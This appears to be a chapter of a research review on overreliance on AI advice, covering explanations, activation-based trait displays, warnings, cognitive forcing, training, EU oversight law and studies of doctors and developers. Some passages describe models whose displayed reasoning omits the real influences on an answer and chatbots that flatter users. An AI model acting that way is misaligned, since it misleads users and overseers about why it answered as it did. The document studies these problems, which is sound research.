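The lower acceptance of answers with flawed reasoning may not be an improvement. In the example that Sun and colleagues published, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, although its reasoning first places the city in California. If the other answers were also right, people who rejected them because of the reasoning relied on the AI too little. Every group in the experiment also had access to the reasoning, so the results can't show whether flawed reasoning is worse than none.

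People may also read the reasoning less critically when they agree with the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues found that trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the model's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed were also less likely to notice the errors.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for problems that participants probably could not solve themselves. Each of the 125 participants, all high school graduates, saw eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The discrimination scores (d′) in the table are calculated from the two shares.

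| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. It therefore improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as arguments for both sides did. For the full reasoning, these figures don't support the study's conclusions that reasoning makes people accept more answers regardless of whether they are right, and that only arguments for both sides help people tell the difference.

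Arguments for and against produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but with only 25 people in each group, the seven-point drop could easily be due to chance. The idea is worth testing with more people.

The full reasoning may have helped because it sometimes looked bad. When people found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly, compared with 87% and 56% when they found it helpful. Confused reasoning may be a warning sign, much like the contradictions in Theta's explanations. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the full reasoning. A tidy summary is quicker to read but may remove that warning.

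### Why displayed reasoning may not show what produced the answer

A model's written reasoning affects its answer, but each word also depends on internal calculations that the text may not describe. For example, a chatbot might lean towards allowing a second pill because the user seems to want one, while its reasoning mentions only the usual dose. Training that rewards correct final answers does not directly reward accurate descriptions of such influences.

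Palod and colleagues cite research showing that correct reasoning was only loosely related to correct answers, and that models did not always follow the reasoning they displayed. Summarizing this reasoning can introduce further errors, since the model that writes the summary may leave out a doubtful step.

An explanation written after the answer may have even less connection to how the model reached it. In one experiment, DeepSeek V3 wrote arguments for answers given by a different model, R1. Participants nevertheless rated 83% of these arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. People's feeling that they understand the AI is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation is accurate.

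Users can still check displayed reasoning for errors, as they would any argument. A wrong dose or a sum that doesn't add up is a reason to look more closely, whether or not the error led to the answer. But even reasoning without visible errors may leave out other influences on the answer.

### A display of the model's internal activity

Some researchers try to avoid this problem by reading the model's activations, the internal numbers that Anthropic's filters also use. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) presents a chat interface that shows users how strongly a model's activations point towards six traits: empathy, toxicity, romantic behaviour, sycophancy, sophistication and robotic style.

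To find the activations linked to a trait such as sycophancy, they instructed a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to be sycophantic in some replies and honest in others. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, v, is a direction in the model's internal space. They then scored the activations, a, at the end of each user message, just before the model replied:

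- Trait score = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖².

The score rises the further the activations point in the sycophantic direction. The interface rescaled the scores and showed them in a circular chart that updated after every message. A second chart traced one trait through the conversation, and the interface highlighted the trait that had just changed most.

Karny and colleagues tested the display on 246 people. Participants read the chatbot's system prompt, predicted the six traits on scales from −10 to +10, chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. Everyone first did this without a display. In a second session with a different chatbot, 81 people again had no display, 85 saw a chart based only on the system prompt, and 80 saw the version that changed during the chat. The main measure was the difference between participants' final ratings and the model's average trait scores.

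In the first session, people's ratings were further from the trait scores after the chat than before it. In the second session, people with either display had errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than people without one. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 64% of people with a display did better than the average person without one. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the changing display than with the fixed chart. The benefit came mostly in conversations with a role-playing chatbot, whose behaviour was harder to predict.

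The display also seems to have limited overconfidence. People who never saw it rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale by the end, although their judgements were no better. People who saw a display showed no such increase.

The improvement is harder to interpret because Karny and colleagues measured errors against the same kind of scores that the display showed. They argue that people couldn't copy the answer from the display, since they had to judge the whole conversation. But someone who watched the chart could have averaged the scores it showed without understanding the chatbot any better.

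One participant ignored the display, found the chatbot's advice on making friends "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest rating for empathy. Karny and colleagues counted this as a large error because the activation score for empathy was negative throughout. The participant may have missed something hidden, or the score may have been a poor measure of how kind the replies were. The researchers checked that the scores closely followed the level of each trait requested in test prompts, but this doesn't show whether the participant or the score was right in an ordinary conversation.

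They also measured how people rated the chatbot's behaviour, not whether they followed its advice. In a better test for sycophancy, independent judges would mark which replies flattered the user. Researchers would then record whether the display made people less likely to follow those replies without making them less likely to follow honest ones.

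## Warnings, forced pauses and user training

Links and explanations help only people who examine them, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. Developers and teachers therefore also try to change how people approach an answer. A warning works only if the user pays attention to it and knows what to check. A forced pause demands more of the user, who has to think about the question before accepting the AI's answer. Training takes place before the user sees an answer and changes what they expect the AI to get wrong.

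ChatGPT could have reminded the woman with the painkillers that it makes mistakes or, before answering, asked her to type in what her doctor had said. A short lesson might have taught her that a chatbot's answer can include a medicine from an earlier conversation.

### Standing warnings

OpenAI at first warned users that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", according to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*. It later replaced this with a line under the chat box saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should consider checking important information. Neither version helps users work out which answers are wrong. Even the older wording, which looks more specific, applies to most answers, because most are about people, places or facts.

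In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026), Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu tested this kind of warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases that fitted two diagnoses about equally well. They then read an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their answer. Half the students saw a prominent warning. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

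The paper's title overstates this result. Students rejected the advice about 85% of the time even without a warning, so a warning had little overreliance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, as the 95% confidence interval allows for a warning that cuts the rate of changed diagnoses to about 8% or raises it to about 32%. Because both diagnoses were defensible, the trial couldn't show whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad.

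### The 400-person experiment

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a warning with two other interventions and measured overreliance and underreliance separately. Four hundred Americans answered two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice was wrong half the time on the logic questions and ranged from far too low to far too high on the jars.

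Each person saw the advice in one of four forms:

- **Ordinary advice:** a recommended answer with an explanation.
- **Disclaimer:** the same text, ending with a reminder to verify the information because the AI might not know the full context.
- **Highlighting:** the same text, with words in pink if the model had given them a probability below about 61%, and in red if it was below about 37%.
- **Implied answer:** an argument or calculation that pointed to an answer without stating it. For the jars, participants had to do the last step of the sum themselves.

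The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. For the jars, any movement towards the AI's estimate counts as following its advice, and advice counts as good if following it would have improved the person's estimate.

| Form of advice | Logic: bad advice followed | Logic: good advice rejected | Jars: bad advice followed | Jars: good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
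| Ordinary | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Implied answer | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance. They also seemed to increase underreliance, though this could be due to chance. If overreliance and underreliance were equally bad, highlighting would be worthwhile only where the AI was wrong in more than about 44% of disagreements. The true threshold is probably higher, because Bo and colleagues also counted people as overreliant if they switched from one wrong answer to another, which left them no worse off.

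Implied answers had a clearer drawback in the jar task, where they significantly reduced overreliance but also significantly increased underreliance. Some people apparently ignored the advice because they did not want to do the sum. With highlighting, people moved towards good estimates as often as before, but the share who adopted them completely fell from 47% to 30%. By contrast, Villavicencio and colleagues found that people followed more advice on medical questions when they saw highlighted words. Developers therefore can't assume that highlighting will make users more careful.

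The disclaimer was the only intervention that reduced both kinds of mistake on the logic questions. The discrimination score (d′), calculated from the table, rose from 0.26 with ordinary advice to 0.70 with the disclaimer. This is surprising, since a general reminder gives people no information about which answer is wrong. The disclaimer may have made them reread the argument, which they could check by reasoning alone.

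But the result is fragile. The improvement in the ratio of good to bad advice followed had a p-value of 0.04. With three interventions and two tasks, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about one in five even if nothing worked. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, and no intervention significantly improved people's final answers on either task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer. Their participants saw it only four times, whereas approval fatigue develops over many prompts.

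After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice. This may be partly because confidence tended to rise when people followed the AI, and following it was probably more common among the wrong decisions than among the right ones. A rise in confidence after reading the advice was not good evidence that someone had used it well.

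Among people who followed the AI on logic questions, only those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was bad than when it was good. People who saw the disclaimer also spent little extra time on the advice, while those who saw implied answers took nearly twice as long on the jars. Participants rated all three interventions as less helpful than ordinary advice.

### Making people think first

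Cognitive forcing means designing a product so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

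They tried three ways of forcing people to think:

- **Answer first:** people made their own choice before they saw the AI's.
- **Wait:** people waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion.
- **Request:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The comparison groups either had no AI or immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation and, in some cases, a confidence score. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

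| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. It also hardly changed the overall score. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once, and about 67% of the time with forced thinking. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss cancelled most of the gain from following bad advice 16 percentage points less often. People probably still became better at telling good advice from bad, since they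 followed bad advice much less often but did only about five points worse when the AI was right.

The benefit was smaller for the complete decision, which also required choosing the best substitute. People followed the AI's wrong suggestion in full 26% of the time with forced thinking and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Users disliked cognitive forcing less than its reputation and the paper's abstract suggest. On five-point scales, they rated the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). The forcing designs also scored lower on trust and on wanting to use the system often, but those differences were not significant. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings could easily pick one that increases overreliance.

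Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited, using a questionnaire on how much people enjoy mental effort. Among those who enjoy it, forced thinking raised the share of fully correct decisions when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups gained about equally on the easier task of finding only the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

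### Forced thinking with language models

People also use language models for long drafts, which can go wrong in more ways than the answer to a question with one best answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks. GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the five contained deliberate errors. Before judging the draft, some participants identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some predicted what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

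People who identified assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who predicted the effect of a change. But no group differed significantly from the group that answered no questions. The abstract's statement that questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore true only in comparison with other question designs. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful, although those questions had the worst results.

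Unadjusted accuracy was highest in the group that received questions about assumptions. But in a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, these questions more than halve the odds of a correct judgement compared with no questions. The effect of the planted errors also changes direction between the two analyses. Ghosh and colleagues may have reversed the coding of right and wrong judgements in the adjusted model, which would explain the conflict. If so, the model would support questions about assumptions, but someone would have to check the data before a developer could rely on that result.

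In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), Su, Rimell and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested withholding a chatbot's full help until the user had made a start. They had 398 people write an essay on the four-day working week. One group had no AI, and another had the full chatbot from the beginning. A third group started with only a tutoring version and got access to the full version once a classifier found a position and a supporting argument in their draft. Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages on the same subject, without AI help.

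The most useful comparison is with a fourth group, whose members each got the full chatbot after the same delay as someone in the third group, whatever they had written. This separates the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting. People who had to unlock the chatbot by writing sent it more prompts than those who only had to wait. They also checked the passages faster and spotted flawed ones about as accurately. Compared with people who had the full chatbot from the start, they spent longer on the essay and less time on the passages, so their total time was about the same.

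These results suggest that early effort can bring later benefits that make up for it. They are weaker evidence about overreliance, because participants checked the passages in a separate task and never had to decide whether to follow advice. Those who worked harder on the essay may simply have known the source material better. Su and colleagues also recruited the fourth group later than the others instead of assigning people to all four groups at random.

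The amount of friction probably also matters. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a study of coloured highlights that marked doubtful or disputed claims. People skimmed the text when there were too few highlights and found it a burden when there were too many.

### When the AI asks the questions

Many assistants now ask a clarifying question or two before they answer, such as whether a user wants to install a new lock alone or hire someone. These questions also interrupt the user, but the user puts effort into stating preferences rather than checking the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that clarifying questions can make people less careful.

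Each of the 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or finding a flat. Each decision had strict requirements, and two of the assistant's three answers broke one of them. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one week. Half the participants answered two clarifying questions first, and the assistant followed the preferences they gave.

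| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions raised acceptance of correct and faulty answers by similar amounts. The discrimination score calculated from these acceptance rates hardly changed (0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them), so people became more willing to accept answers but not much better at judging them. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers suited people's preferences better. But accepting the faulty answers was still a mistake, because they broke a stated requirement.

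People accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. They may have considered the installation settled because they had already discussed it. When the assistant asked questions, people felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but their general trust in it did not measurably change, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the problem.

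Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the topics they have asked the user about, or ask the user afterwards to compare the answer with the original requirements. The second idea would turn a clarifying question into a forced pause, but they did not test it in this experiment. Factual errors may be harder to catch than broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six found the broken requirement and only one found the factual error.

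### Chatbots with an organization's name on them

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues suggest that putting an institution's brand on a chatbot may make it harder for people to judge how far to trust its answers. A passenger asking about a refund has more reason to believe the airline's own chatbot than a general one, because the airline knows its rules and is responsible for its website, but the airline's name does not make the underlying model more accurate. The reviewers found little research on such chatbots in real settings, so the size of any effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by showing people the same right and wrong answers with and without an institution's name.

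Of the measures Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings are among the easiest for an organization to add and have the weakest and most mixed results. Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps a warning would have to change: whether people suspect an error, whether they check, and whether the check affects their decision. In one experiment, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Most studies record only the final decision, so when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell which step went wrong.

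A warning may not protect the organization either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have penalized lawyers for not checking citations that an AI invented. Customers have less time and knowledge than lawyers, so it makes sense to put more of the burden on the organization.

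### Training

People can learn an AI system's weaknesses by practising on questions and being told after each one whether the AI was right. Warren and colleagues found that telling people whether an answer was correct strongly affected their trust. But a short practice session may mislead them. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a learner who sees 20 randomly chosen answers has a 12% chance of seeing no mistakes. A trainer can include extra mistakes, but then has to explain how often they really occur, or learners will trust the AI too little.

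Teaching people about an AI's typical errors should be more efficient. Someone who knows that a chatbot makes most of its mistakes in answers about doses can concentrate on checking those, as they could with an accurate low-confidence label. Unlike a general warning, this teaching improves what Lee and See call specificity. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people verify errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues call the approach promising but note that it still has little evidence behind it.

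General AI literacy courses cover more topics, but users may forget them more easily when making a decision. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course. They worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The physicians were randomly assigned to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors. About 70% of each group consulted the suggestions, and the physicians given flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

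Twenty hours of training therefore did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The trial also can't show how long any benefit lasts.

Using AI may also change people's attitudes to it, even without a course. In *ChatGPT Versus Expert Feedback on Clinical Reasoning Questions*, Çiçek, Ülker and colleagues gave 129 first-year medical students feedback on three practice tests, from either an AI or experts. The students who got AI feedback were more critical of AI afterwards. They may have learned where it fails or may just have liked it less, and this does not show that they would reject more bad advice. A better trial would test trained and untrained people on right and wrong AI answers straight after the course and again six months later.

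### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also covers the labelling of AI-generated content. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the article's starting date. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI may prevent deception, but it does little to calibrate their trust. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery influenced people about as much when they thought an AI had written it as when they thought a human had.

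Article 14 goes further but applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It would probably not cover an ordinary chatbot conversation about painkillers. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The article explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

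The original deadline for most high-risk systems was also August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to achieve Article 14's aim without the other abilities the article lists. After explaining the faults to participants, Zheng and colleagues asked whether they had noticed each one. People who had noticed the specific fault accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected something was wrong accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Hearing the explanation first may have led some people to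 misremember, but a vague suspicion still seems to have had almost no effect on what people did.

A company could show that its oversight works by giving its overseers a mix of right and wrong outputs during normal work and recording how many of each they accept. A signed statement that staff know about automation bias would be much cheaper, but regulators would learn very little from it.

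## Reliance on AI in medicine and software work

Most of the experiments on warnings, explanations and confidence displays used novices with little to gain or lose. Doctors and software developers might rely on AI more carefully, because they know their subjects and can hurt a patient or break a product by following bad advice, though they often work under time pressure. This is hard to test because researchers can't plant errors in the care of real patients. They can control the errors in invented cases, but those lack real stakes. If they study real work instead, they often don't know when the AI was wrong.

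### Doctors who received flawed advice

Experience only partly protects doctors from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

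| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged over half of those mammograms. The researchers made up the suggestions, so better models have not made the result obsolete. A real product would probably be wrong less often, so its errors could do less damage overall but also be less expected.

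*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a similar test, a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi led in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course in AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received the original recommendations, while the rest received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

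Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the main diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. A reasonable alternative diagnosis earned half marks, according to a copy of the trial's registration on MedPath, so these scores are not the percentages of diagnoses that were correct.

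The effect on the three flawed cases was probably about twice the average effect. If the errors made no difference to the other three cases, a 14-point gap across all six means a 28-point gap on the flawed ones.

But the trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Part of the gap may exist because correct advice raised the comparison group's score. OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. However, the trial measured how doctors respond to a mistake, and that response may change much more slowly.

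*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement, especially if they saw the AI's explanation first. This supports the "answer first" design that Buçinca and colleagues tested on meal photos, at least for doctors with time to use it.

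### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a tool to help doctors recognize which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

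Physicians with the tool scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light seems more likely than the general accuracy figure to explain the gain, because only the traffic light differed between good and bad advice. But everyone in the group saw both, so the trial can't separate their effects.

Because half the advice was wrong, doctors could also have raised their average score by becoming more suspicious of all of it, so the result doesn't show that the tool helped them tell good advice from bad. The three other models may also have spotted the planted errors more easily than they would spot ChatGPT's own mistakes, since different models sometimes share misconceptions.

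This test still used invented cases. Field trials of calibration tools inside working products are rare, and Wischnewski and colleagues' 2023 review found none. A hospital could run such a trial by turning on the traffic light for a random half of its doctors. Specialists would then review a sample of cases from both groups and count how often doctors followed wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice.

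*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in real clinics of PreA, an assistant that is not a calibration tool. The researchers checked whether PreA had changed what physicians wrote in their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes written with PreA's help from notes written without it, and the two did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests, treatment or two other areas. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence against overreliance, because if PreA's assessments were usually right, doctors who followed all of them could write much the same notes as doctors who ignored them.

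### When doctors reject good advice

A doctor who follows an AI too readily may still do better than one who works alone if the AI is nearly always right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). In 477 readings, pathologists using the AI correctly diagnosed a case they had misdiagnosed without it. Even if they had accepted every wrong prediction, these corrections would have outnumbered those errors by about four to one.

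Doctors don't always get this benefit, because they also reject good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked on written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The trial used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the gap between doctors and the best model may now be wider.

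Newer results are somewhat better for doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved with AI, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. But doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that also found no advantage for the combination over AI alone. Medical Economics also reports that algorithm aversion tends to be strongest among highly trained experts.

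Experts therefore make both mistakes, following planted errors and overriding advice that is better than their own judgement.

### What happened when the public asked about symptoms

Patients also have to work out which symptoms to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, participants chose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web. A control group used whatever they normally would, most often a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

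The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one when talking with a person | Chose the right level of care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

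The models lost some accuracy because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 users began with incomplete information, and only seven of them added more later. The woman with the painkillers had a similar problem when she worded her question wrongly. The models also made their own errors. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in nearly the same words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

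Participants then dropped many of the right suggestions. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, while participants' final answers listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. If participants had chosen at random from the models' suggestions, about 34% of their choices would have been relevant, so they could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

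The comparison probably favors the models somewhat. The models received a complete scenario written by doctors, which no patient can supply. An answer also counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so a model that gave a long list would have had an advantage over people who named only one or two.

The data come from August to October 2024, and developers have since released much better models. A model that asks good follow-up questions could recover some of the missing information, but people would still have to recognize the best suggestion. Tests without people may not reveal the problem. When Bean and colleagues had another model play the patient, that model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. OpenAI's tests with simulated users in distress could have the same weakness.

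### Whether endoscopists lose skill

Doctors who use AI every day might also become worse at working without it, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The system was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the system was introduced.

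The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The main objection is that the study has no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so other changes between autumn and winter, such as workload or the kinds of patients referred, could have lowered the rate. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more often male, which tends to raise it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the reason for referral was unknown in 37% of cases. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre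 Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The fall may also matter less for patients than the headline result suggests. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), but these adenomas were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, and that this would be harmful only if endoscopists could no longer manage when the AI failed. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, much like Bainbridge's proposal for a period of manual control in every shift. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials should test whether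 the effect is real.

A Norwegian trial did not find deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

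| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while it was on. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Among the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian trial also compared the same people over time without a control group, and it used a different AI system. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven. Settling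 the question would take a trial that randomly assigns endoscopists to long periods with and without AI.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well and cared about. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Bowley (2026) recalls in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers nevertheless thought AI was speeding them up.

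The slowdown finding applies to tools from early 2025 and is now out of date, but developers' misjudgement of how AI affects their speed may persist. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the claim that AI slows developers down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. Bowley warns against citing the result for returning developers as proof of an 18% productivity gain, because METR considers the data unreliable.

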